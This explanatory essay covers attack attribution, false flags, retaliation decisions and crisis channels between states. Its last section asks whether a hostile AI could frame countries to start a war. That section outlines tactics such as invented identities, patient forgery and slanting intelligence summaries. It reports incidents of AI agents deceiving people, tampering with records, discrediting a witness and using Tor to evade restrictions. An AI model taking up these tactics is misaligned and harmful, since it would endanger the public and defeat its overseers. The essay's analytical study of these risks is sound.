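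A denial becomes more credible when the accused government does something that would be dangerous if it were guilty, such as letting foreign investigators question its officials, handing over a suspect or giving a neutral laboratory samples to test. Offering its records before it knows what the accuser has found also makes its denial more credible, because a guilty government would risk more that way than by waiting and answering each charge.

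North Korea offered a joint investigation the day after the FBI accused it of hacking Sony Pictures. The offer was weak evidence of innocence, since North Korea threatened "grave consequences" if Washington refused and would have controlled what investigators saw of its networks. The United States declined the offer, which would also have required it to reveal how it got its evidence.

Innocent governments also have reasons to refuse inspections. The servers that would clear a country of an attack may contain evidence of its spying, and its military will not want foreigners to learn how its networks are arranged. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than people tend to assume. If both sides can agree on a third country, it could examine the servers and report only whether the evidence supports the accusation.

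### Inquiries and hotlines

An international inquiry helped to settle a dangerous case of mistaken identity between Russia and Britain. On the night of 21 October 1904, during Russia's war with Japan, the Russian Baltic fleet fired on British fishing boats at Dogger Bank in the North Sea. The Russians mistook the boats for Japanese torpedo boats and killed some of the fishermen. Some people in Britain talked of war, but the two governments agreed to an inquiry by admirals from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary. The inquiry reported in February 1905 that no torpedo boats had been there. Russia paid £66,000 in compensation.

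The inquiry took four months and was useful because Britain was prepared to wait. It also helped that nobody disputed whose ships had fired. A framed government would have to show that it was not involved at all, and might not have the evidence.

A *hotline* is a direct, prearranged line of communication between governments. It works much faster than an inquiry but proves less. Washington and Moscow set one up for written messages in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, apparently by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Without the message, Moscow might have thought the United States was joining the war. The Soviets did not have to trust Johnson completely, because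 they could watch where the aircraft went.

In 1971 the two countries also promised to tell each other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. This came close to the reassurance Schelling had wanted after mischief by a third party.

Cyberattacks give governments much less to observe. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 on a channel for discussing them, and Obama's government used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Russia kept denying involvement. The channel could carry an accusation reliably, but neither side could use it to test the answer. A hotline is most useful when a quick check can settle the question, as one did after the Mumbai hoax call.

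### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two countries also began a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. According to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue, and officials have been preparing it as part of the two countries' trade negotiations.

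The US and Chinese governments have announced an agreement to build a channel between them, but there is no public sign yet that it could handle a crisis. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. On 19 November Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details still had to be settled, and United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks.

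The Shenzhen meeting also produced an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent described it on television, but no written statement included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Because it is unwritten, it would do little to help either country convince the other that a machine had not carried out an attack.

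Much depends on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with minor alerts, while a high one might exclude early signs that would help them recognise a larger attack.

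Governments can also pass on only what they know. Triolo said both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents to them. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have spent days investigating it as an American attack before anyone in Washington knew about the break-in.

A warning sent before any accusation would be more credible than a later denial, because the sender is admitting something that might have stayed hidden, but the warning could still be a lie. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and a government that had ordered an attack would have a reason to report it as an accident. The government receiving the warning would want the company's logs, and Triolo thought that whether the channel survived would depend on how well it protected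 sensitive information.

A channel also fails if nobody answers. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who already knew their counterparts would find it easier to ask them about an attack before making an accusation, though regular contact would not prove who had carried it out.

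## When do governments retaliate without being sure who attacked?

Investigators eventually name a culprit for most large attacks on powerful countries, but a government may have to decide how to respond before the investigators are sure. Whether it should retaliate depends on how likely the suspect is to be guilty and how bad a mistake would be.

### How sure is sure enough?

Let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty, b the gain from punishing a guilty suspect and c the cost of striking an innocent one, with both compared to doing nothing. Retaliating brings the gain with probability p and the cost with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average if

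p × b > (1 − p) × c,

which rearranges to

p > c / (b + c).

If c is three times b, the government should strike only if it is more than 75 percent sure. If c equals b, 50 percent is enough.

Retaliation might stop further attacks and discourage other enemies, but it can also kill innocent people and start a war with a country that had done nothing. The likely benefits and harms depend on how the government plans to retaliate. Wrongly imposing sanctions does less harm than wrongly bombing a city, and a government can lift sanctions when it learns of its mistake. The same evidence may therefore justify sanctions but not air strikes.

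Nobody can measure b and c precisely, but the rule is still useful because it shows that two officials who agree about the evidence may disagree about retaliation only because they differ over how much a mistake would matter. After the USS Cole bombing, for example, Presidents Clinton and Bush suspected the right group but wanted conclusive evidence before retaliating, which is a very high threshold.

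### Allowing for a framer

Suppose someone attacks a country's power grid and the evidence points to the country's main rival. Before looking at the evidence, the government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the rival did it, a 5 percent chance that someone else did it to frame the rival, and a 35 percent chance that someone else did it for another reason (these figures are invented).

A guilty rival would try to cover its tracks, so it would leave evidence like this only 50 percent of the time. A framer would leave it on purpose and manage it 90 percent of the time. Anyone else would leave it by accident 5 percent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the evidence and divides by the total, so the probability that the rival is guilty is

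(0.60 × 0.50) / (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.05) ≈ 83%.

A second government has the same evidence but worries more about framing, so its starting probabilities are 50 percent for the rival, 20 percent for a framer and 30 percent for anyone else.

| Suspect | Chance of leaving this evidence | First government, before and after | Second government, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 50% | 60% → 83% | 50% → 56% |
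| Framer | 90% | 5% → 12% | 20% → 40% |
| Anyone else | 5% | 35% → 5% | 30% → 3% |

With a threshold of 75 percent, the first government strikes and the second does not. A government that expects framing is therefore less likely to punish an innocent rival, but also a guilty one, which can claim it is being framed and have a good chance of escaping punishment.

The second government needs evidence that is hard to fake. If a framer could produce it only 10 percent of the time, the government would, by the same calculation, be 88 percent sure of the rival's guilt and could retaliate with more confidence than the first government had.

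### Suspects who hide behind one another

A government's starting suspicions depend on how often each country attacks, which depends partly on whom each country expects the victim to blame. The example leaves this out by treating the suspicions as fixed. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model that includes it.

Several potential attackers face one defender. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for everything it knows about a possible attack, and chooses whom to punish, if anyone. It can err by missing an attack, blaming the wrong attacker, or raising a false alarm when nobody has attacked. The defender follows the threshold rule above. The researchers scale the payoffs so that b and c add up to 1, which makes the threshold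 1 − b.

A potential attacker weighs what it would gain from attacking against how much attacking would raise its risk of punishment. This is one reason false alarms weaken deterrence. If a country risks punishment even when no attack has happened, it has less to lose by attacking.

If one country becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less risk of punishment, so they attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues think this helps explain why Russian hackers have posed as North Koreans and used Iranian tools, since North Korea and Iran already had a reputation for hacking. They also criticise the American cyber strategy of 2018 for concentrating on China and Russia, because neglecting other countries encourages them to attack and gives China and Russia more suspects to hide behind.

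Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence in the model, but it can backfire. In a hypothetical example, Iran suspects Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. It fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects always look Israeli, while the Saudi attacks it detects are equally likely to look Israeli or unmistakably Saudi. After an attack that looks Israeli, Iran is 76 percent sure that Israel did it, so it retaliates. The threat of retaliation deters each country from taking some of its opportunities to attack.

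Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. It can no longer be sure who launched the attacks that look Saudi, so it stops punishing Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now really Saudi, so Iran's confidence about those also drops below 75 percent. Iran then punishes neither country, and both attack whenever they can.

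Too much certainty about some attacks can also weaken deterrence. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only a quarter of North Korea's attacks. When they don't find it, they become more likely to suspect a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate. In the worked example, North Korea then attacks at 33 percent of its opportunities instead of 25 percent.

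These examples show that better attribution can do harm, but not that it often does. Iran's confidence starts barely above its threshold, so a small change can stop it from retaliating. The attackers also have to know roughly how good the defender's attribution is.

In another version of the model, one attacker can imitate the others. It prefers to imitate a country that is aggressive and easy to copy, and whose attacks the defender usually detects and recognises. A country whose attacks are easy to recognise makes a good scapegoat because the defender has little reason to suspect anyone else when the evidence points to that country.

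No attacker in this model gains or loses from what happens to another, so the imitator only wants to escape punishment. Someone trying to start a catalytic war has another reason to frame others, and would look for a suspect that the victim was ready to attack. The model therefore probably understates how tempting framing would be for such an attacker.

Baliga and colleagues also suggest that misattribution could sometimes limit a conflict. If a victim retaliates secretly against an innocent country, that country may not know who attacked it and may do nothing. This is more plausible for cyberattacks than for air strikes, because a country that is bombed usually knows whose aircraft they were.

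### When doing nothing is better

A government may also decide not to accuse an attacker that it has identified. In 2007 Israel bombed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria did not acknowledge the attack at first and did not blame Israel. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan to make it release a detained fishing captain, and Japan did not accuse China directly. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) explains such restraint with a model called the blame game.

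One country decides whether to attack, and the victim decides whether to blame it. The attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, for instance because the victim can hit back or because exposure would damage its position abroad. Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain, g. Blaming an invulnerable one costs the victim C, because it looks weak or provokes another attack. Saying nothing has its own cost, n, such as public anger at the government's inaction. A victim that does not know whether the attacker is vulnerable should blame it if the probability that it is exceeds

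(C − n) / (g + C).

(The paper's conclusion prints a different formula, but this one follows from the payoffs.)

This is the probability that blame would hurt the attacker, not that the attacker is guilty, but the threshold for guilt changes in the same way if doing nothing is harmful. When c is three times b, the threshold is 75 percent if inaction does no harm, 50 percent if the harm equals b, and 25 percent if it is twice b. Public outrage can therefore make a government willing to strike on weak evidence, even though outrage is not evidence of who is guilty.

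The model also explains why Syria kept quiet. Syria very probably knew that Israel was responsible but had no good way to hurt it, and accusing Israel without retaliating would have drawn attention to Syria's weakness. Edwards and colleagues conclude that tolerating an attack can be rational even when the public objects. They also find that a victim rarely gains from improving its own ability to attribute attacks, because an invulnerable attacker will attack anyway.

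In this model, a third party can break the peace between two countries by attacking one of them. The victim blames the other country, which then attacks the victim in response. The victim assigns blame only if it is confident that doing so would hurt the accused country, and the accused country attacks only if it thinks it has more to gain than to lose.

Edwards and colleagues leave out victims that knowingly blame an innocent country. This keeps their model simple but excludes the worst kind of opportunistic blame.

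### Threats against an unknown attacker

A government can try to deter anonymous attacks by announcing in advance how it will respond. After an attack, the damage is done and the government may decide that the evidence is too weak to act on. Attackers who expect this will be less afraid. Baliga and colleagues find that a binding policy reduces attacks, but that retaliating more is not always the best policy.

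In one of their worked examples, a government without such a policy retaliates half the time, whether the signal is vague or strong. With a policy, it ignores the vague signal, which is equally likely whether or not anyone has attacked. It retaliates 75 percent of the time after the strong one, just enough to deter the less determined attackers. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) similarly recommends that the US government retaliate harshly when the origin of an attack is clear and show restraint when it isn't.

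In 2010 Richard Clarke, a former White House official, and Robert Knake suggested holding governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory. Baliga and colleagues object that this would lead to retaliation on evidence as weak as the location of a server. They note that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi during the Solar Sunrise intrusions, which turned out to be the work of three teenagers.

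Israel has applied a similar rule on land. In 2008, after Palestinian Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza, Israel said it would hold Hamas, which governed the territory, accountable for every attack from there. Edwards and colleagues say that Hamas has usually restrained the smaller group as a result. Under this policy, Israel has less need to know who fired, but anyone who can fire a rocket from Gaza can bring Israeli retaliation on Hamas.

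Threats about nuclear terrorism have been vaguer. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, President George W. Bush said the United States would hold it "fully accountable" if it passed nuclear weapons or material to others, without saying what this meant or how much proof he would need. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* defends this ambiguity because nobody knows how well attribution would work and the attack could take many forms. A vague threat lets a government hold back if the evidence is poor, whereas a government that had promised automatic retaliation would have to break its word or risk punishing the wrong party.

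Whether an uncertain government retaliates can also depend on the weapons it has. In 2018 the United States left open the possibility of answering a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. In Baliga and colleagues' model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, while a milder one can weaken it, because an uncertain defender is tempted to use the milder weapon instead. They admit that the model leaves out some objections to the American policy, such as the danger of normalizing the first use of nuclear weapons. Deterrence can also fail, and retaliating against the wrong party would then do much more harm with a more destructive weapon.

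A government might be able to retaliate without knowing who attacked if the attacker makes demands. It could threaten the interests that the demands reveal, for example by sending more troops to a country that the attacker wants them to leave. This does not work if the demands are false, because the government would then be threatening the interests of the framed party. It also does not work if the attacker makes no demands, because the government would not know what to threaten.

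### How much doubt the public will accept

Voters can punish leaders who don't retaliate, so several researchers have tested how voters respond to doubt about who attacked. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between two scenarios. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70 percent certain that China had carried out a cyberattack on the United States in one scenario, and 40 percent certain that Britain had in the other. The scenarios also differed in the form of retaliation and the risk of escalation.

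Public support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell. The researchers put the threshold for support at about 60 percent certainty, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024). If people were weighing expected benefit against expected harm, this would mean they considered striking an innocent country one and a half times as bad as punishing a guilty one was good. But the choices included economic and diplomatic measures, so the threshold for a military strike may be higher.

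The threshold also depended on the suspect. At 50 percent certainty, people were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain, and whether a country was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats. People may have mistakenly counted China's hostility twice, since the agencies should already have considered it when they arrived at 50 percent. The difference could also be reasonable, because wrongly punishing an ally may do the United States more harm than wrongly punishing a rival. Either way, an attacker trying to frame another country would find it easier to get Americans to support retaliation if they already disliked that country.

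Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied the type of attack, the damage, and the certainty and speed of attribution. Uncertain and slow attribution reduced public support for retaliation more than anything else, for both physical attacks and cyberattacks. The amount of damage made no clear difference, although earlier surveys had found more support for retaliation when people died. Delay makes an attempt to frame someone else less likely to succeed, because a government that waits for better evidence will face less public pressure to strike.

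Researchers disagree about whether doubt about who attacked prevents retaliation or only makes it milder. Jardine and Porter found in *Pick Your Poison* (2020) that uncertain attribution reduced support for the more severe options, and concluded that it hinders deterrence but helps to limit escalation. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) argue that deniable attacks make retaliation more likely but less intense. Denials may also reduce the public's desire to escalate, even when the culprit is obvious. The survey experiments in *Denying the Obvious* found that they did, but an earlier study by Pischedda and Cheon found no significant effect.

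The public does not always want to retaliate, even when there is a strong suspect. In 2020 hackers got into American government networks through updates to software made by SolarWinds, and US agencies thought Russia was probably responsible. Most of the 2,500 Americans polled did not support retaliation, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*.

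These experiments are better evidence about small differences in support than about what people would do after a massacre. The respondents had not lost anyone, and they were given a percentage, which governments rarely publish. After a real attack, the public depends on officials and reporters to say how strong the evidence is. Schulzke argues in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* that uncertain attribution makes it harder for the public to understand threats.

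### Haste and wars already planned

In August 1964 the United States retaliated for an attack that almost certainly never happened. On 2 August North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the Maddox and another destroyer reported a second attack. Captain John Herrick, the commander on the spot, soon warned that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and suggested a full evaluation before any further action.

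President Lyndon Johnson did not wait for confirmation. He announced air strikes on television before midnight in Washington on the day the reports of a second attack arrived. On 7 August Congress authorised him to use force in South-East Asia, with only two senators voting against. Officials had drafted a similar resolution months earlier. An NSA historian later concluded that there had been no second attack and that the agency had presented its intercepts misleadingly.

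Johnson faced an election in three months and his opponent was accusing him of weakness, so waiting was politically risky. The real attack on 2 August also made a second one easy to believe. Following Herrick's suggestion might have delayed the strikes by only a few days, which would have done little military harm because the destroyers had reported no damage.

Officials can also blame the right attacker and hit the wrong target. In August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaida bombed two American embassies in Africa, the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. It said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to nerve gas production. The nerve gas claim rested largely on a soil sample, and the US government never published convincing proof.

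After September 11, 2001, the United States correctly blamed al-Qaida and began bombing Afghanistan, where the group was based, less than four weeks later. But in a Time/CNN poll two days after the attacks, 78 percent of Americans thought it likely that Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, was personally involved. In August 2003, five months after the invasion of Iraq, 69 percent still thought so in a Washington Post poll. The commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that Iraq had cooperated in them.

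The belief that Saddam Hussein was involved in the September 11 attacks was already common before the government began its campaign for war. The government's main public argument was about weapons, but officials also repeatedly mentioned Iraq and September 11 together, which probably helped the belief last. President Bush said in September 2003 that there was no evidence of Saddam's involvement, but by then American troops were in Baghdad. It is hard to tell how much the belief contributed to support for the invasion, because people who already wanted the war may have been more willing to believe it.

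Some US officials considered attacking Iraq before they knew much about who was responsible for the September 11 attacks. On the afternoon of the attacks, an aide noted that the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, wanted to know whether the information was good enough to hit Saddam Hussein at the same time as bin Laden. Six days later his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, argued in a memo that if there was even a 10 percent chance that Saddam was behind the attacks, eliminating that threat should have the highest priority. Wolfowitz thought the chance was much higher.

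Read as a threshold for war, 10 percent implies that the harm of attacking an innocent Iraq would be only a ninth as large as the benefit of punishing a guilty one. This makes sense only for someone who already considered Saddam dangerous enough to remove. If a government would welcome a war whoever was guilty, its c is negative, and under the rule it should strike however weak the evidence is. Israel's ministers were close to this position when they attacked the PLO after the Argov shooting.

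## Could an AI attacker turn states against one another and escape the backlash?

An *AI attacker* is an AI system that pursues its own hostile aims rather than serving as a tool that people direct. Nobody has publicly identified one that tried to start a war between states, so arguments about whether one could succeed draw on the record of human attackers, the work of a few strategists and storytellers, and how AI agents have behaved in tests.

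### Why it might work

Unlike a terrorist group that wants recruits and concessions, an AI attacker might have no reason to claim credit. If it only wanted to weaken the governments able to shut it down, it could stay silent after every attack.

An AI attacker would also be good at imitating people and groups, and could keep up many invented identities at once. The experiments in which AI agents posed as known hacking groups did not establish whether the agents would have fooled an analyst, but the imitation took very little expert labour.

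Patience might matter more, because years of server-rental records are hard to forge, but an attacker that starts early enough can create real ones by renting servers in the framed party's usual way. Few intelligence services would tie up skilled staff for that long on a plan they may never use. Companies replace their AI models often, though, so an AI attacker would need to keep a copy of itself running somewhere else or find a way to pass the plan on.

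An AI attacker could also use copies of itself to prepare many false flags at once. The Pentagon planners of 1963 worried that anyone who helped stage an attack might talk about it later. Extra copies of a model don't add that risk, although they need more computers.

The victims might need little persuading to fight each other, since in the historical cases that ended in war, leaders already wanted to fight. An AI attacker could follow the public statements of every pair of rival states and wait for a moment when this is true, as it was in the spring of 1982, before Israel invaded Lebanon. This is the most persuasive part of the case that an AI could turn states against one another, because choosing the right moment is easier than producing a perfect forgery and has mattered more.

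### Johnson on catalytic war

James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, makes the main academic argument in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021). He accepts that many people considered catalytic nuclear war unworkable, but argues that digital technology has changed this, and that provoking two nuclear powers is becoming more accessible to an armed group than building a bomb.

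A shorter version, the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, gives his reasons. Nuclear command systems collect more data than officials can check in a crisis. As these systems become more automated, their operators may trust a warning without understanding how the software produced it. Fabricated videos can also spread before anyone debunks them, and people tend to believe the ones that fit what they already think.

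Johnson also describes a "double-sided" attack, in which the attacker hits both states and each blames the other. Both then have a real injury to avenge. But investigators also have two sets of evidence, and the deception could collapse if the two governments shared their findings, which rivals in a crisis may be unwilling to do.

His main real example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too. The episode shows that a crude fake can fool a minister of a nuclear power, but he only wrote a tweet, and a denial from Israel's defence ministry was enough to end the matter. The Mumbai hoax call in 2008 had caused more alarm without any AI.

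The rest of the case depends on scenarios that Johnson labels fictional. In one, someone floods social media with false satellite images of a country's mobile missile launchers on the move. Its rival can't tell whether the images are genuine and attacks first. Johnson adds that the story could end differently if software exposed the images or the accused country reassured its rival privately. A government with good satellites of its own could also look for the launchers. The scenario is more plausible for a country that has few satellites and fears losing its weapons in a first strike, the situation that worried Schelling.

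The attackers in these scenarios are states or armed groups that use AI. Johnson therefore addresses how easily victims might believe false evidence, but says little about whether an AI would want to deceive them or could do so without human help. A review in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) called his later book the most important on preventing nuclear war in recent years. Johnson has also complained that science fiction, above all *The Terminator*, has distorted what people expect of military AI (*In the AI age, the world must work together*, 2021).

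### An AI that starts a war in fiction

An AI starts a war between major powers in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, a 2025 story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. The AI, called U3, develops its own goals while appearing to cooperate with the company that made it. It covertly takes control of the company's systems, sabotages the safety measures and spreads copies of itself to rival countries. It then fabricates intelligence to start a conventional war, which weakens human resistance before U3 releases engineered diseases.

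The story makes the plan easier to picture, but it is not evidence that the plan would work, because Clymer decides whether each step succeeds. He makes U3 far more capable than any human before the war begins, and gives it hidden factories and human collaborators so it can survive the collapse it causes. An AI without those advantages would face a much harder task.

The story does raise the possibility that the attacker is already inside the systems governments use to judge evidence. An intruder who plants false clues usually fails because other records contradict them. An AI that helped sort a government's intelligence could leave those contradictions out of its summaries. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, report that AI already helps collect and analyse intelligence, and that Anthropic agreed in 2024 to provide its models to American intelligence agencies through the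 data company Palantir. They expect governments to use such systems more directly in decisions about going to war.

Erskine and Miller see the danger in *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a computer produces, and in leaders who treat a statistical prediction as a considered judgement, not in an AI that escapes human control. But an AI attacker would benefit from the same habit. There is no public evidence that anyone has found a hostile AI inside an intelligence agency's software. An agency could protect itself by having people read a sample of the original reports, or by comparing summaries from unrelated models.

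Other accounts of AI takeover don't depend on a false flag. Metacast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023) lists several routes that Shulman, who writes about AI risk, described in an interview. An AI might threaten to use biological weapons, seize infrastructure through cyberattacks, or offer technology to countries that cooperate with it. The offer would exploit rivalry openly, since each country would fear what its enemy might gain by accepting. Someone could therefore take the risk of a hostile AI very seriously and still think the AI would be unlikely to frame anyone.

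### Why war might be a bad bargain

Even the winner of a war loses something by fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model in which two sides either agree to divide some resources or fight over them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has a 40 percent chance of winning everything, and that each side would lose 10 percent of the total by fighting. On average, war would leave the AI with 30 percent and humans with 50 percent, so any deal that gives the AI between 30 and 50 percent is better for both. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win or if neither trusts the other to keep the deal. Goldstein thinks both problems are especially likely between humans and AI, because AI's abilities are hard to measure and can grow quickly.

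In a catalytic war, other people suffer most of the harm from the fighting, which makes war look more attractive to the attacker. But the fighting may also destroy things the attacker needs. An AI runs on chips and electricity. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and is also one of the most likely places for a war between the United States and China. Even a conventional war there could stop the supply of new chips for years. A nuclear war could destroy power grids, factories and the people who run them. Clymer avoids this problem by giving U3 its own factories, but no AI system has its own factories today.

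War would also give governments more control over computing. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, it closed private radio stations or put them under the navy's control. A government at war today could take over data centres, cut connections with the enemy and require companies to identify their customers. An AI that rented computers under false names would have more trouble staying hidden.

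A supporter of the tactic could reply that governments at war also adopt new weapons quickly and check them less carefully. Demand for military AI might give AI systems more computing power and authority. This would help an attacker running inside a military system the government wanted to expand, but it would do little for one hiding on a commercial server, where investigators looking for enemy agents might find it by accident.

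The attacker might also try to provoke something less than a war. Sanctions or a breakdown in talks could stop two governments from cooperating against it, and would not damage its chips. Governments also need less certainty to impose sanctions than to drop bombs, so weaker false evidence might be enough. But if the governments are only quarrelling, their police and intelligence agencies are still free to investigate. The attacker also can't control how far the quarrel goes, and a dispute large enough to give it much protection might become the nuclear war it needed to avoid.

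Exposure would be worse for an AI than for a state. Israel survived the Lavon affair, and Russia would keep its army and nuclear weapons even if its role in Olympic Destroyer were proven. Two countries that learned an AI had tricked them into fighting would have a common enemy. They might also restrict other AI systems that had nothing to do with the attack.

The states would first have to believe that an AI was responsible, though. A state that had carried out the attack itself would be glad to blame a rogue AI, so the victim would have good reason to distrust that explanation from its enemy. The victim would need evidence it could check, such as logs from a company in a third country. If the victim had already retaliated, the two countries would also have real deaths to blame on each other.

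Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that AI agents "launched a cyberattack" on Hugging Face. That incident made an AI acting without orders a realistic suspect in later attacks. An AI attacker would therefore find it harder to provoke retaliation against a state it framed. The uncertainty could still protect the AI from punishment, since a victim who can't tell who attacked may not retaliate against anyone. It might also help guilty states, because suspicion could fall on an AI instead.

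The balance of these arguments depends on how powerful the AI is. A weak one couldn't carry out the plan, and one much stronger than every government wouldn't need to trick them. Goldstein leaves extremely powerful systems out of his model for the same reason, comparing them to people who step on ant-hills. The tactic suits an AI that governments could still defeat if they identified it and worked together. But such an AI would depend heavily on infrastructure that people own, so a major war would be dangerous for it.

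### What AI agents have done

The best evidence of deception by AI agents outside a closed test comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026 it ran two hacking exercises 122 times in total, using seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions that went beyond the exercise, some of which targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

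In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI had asked it to solve a hacking exercise and had not told it to deceive anyone.

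Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code was malware. The agent then used another false account to try to discredit him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Reuters that the agent had moved from hacking to "interactive deception" (Carrier Management, 2026).

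Of these cases, this one comes closest to turning suspicion on somebody else, but it isn't a false flag. The agent attacked a witness's credibility, and the reports don't suggest that it tried to make it look as if Demir wrote the malware. Its invented identities didn't belong to a real country or group that anyone could have punished.

The deception also failed. The maintainer refused the code, and one of the agent's attempts to hide led to its discovery. The agent had used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI's security staff noticed the Tor traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

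AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise legitimately, although agents also broke the rules in runs without that mistake. It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. An agent may behave differently when it knows people are real than when it thinks they are part of a game.

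The Hugging Face intrusion involved far more agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated their conduct with a researcher from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete records of what they had done, mainly to fool the automated program that they believed would score their test. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

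Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing the test so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. An attacker could similarly sacrifice some false flags to learn how investigators respond and improve the next ones. Nobody has found AI agents doing that, and these agents were only trying to get better scores. But the investigation covered mainly one week, and the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so they could have missed a rare attempt to frame someone.

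A broader review by METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion the month before the intrusion. It found that agents with hard tasks routinely took deceptive actions to finish them or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Starting a war to weaken human governments would be such an action. The agents in July were more resourceful than many people expected, but they too were trying to complete a task.

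No published case shows an AI framing a third party to redirect retaliation. But evidence shows that agents can invent identities, respond to being caught and tamper with records without being told to. An attacker would need all of these abilities, though an agent that has them doesn't necessarily want to start a war.

### Which of the five steps would be easier?

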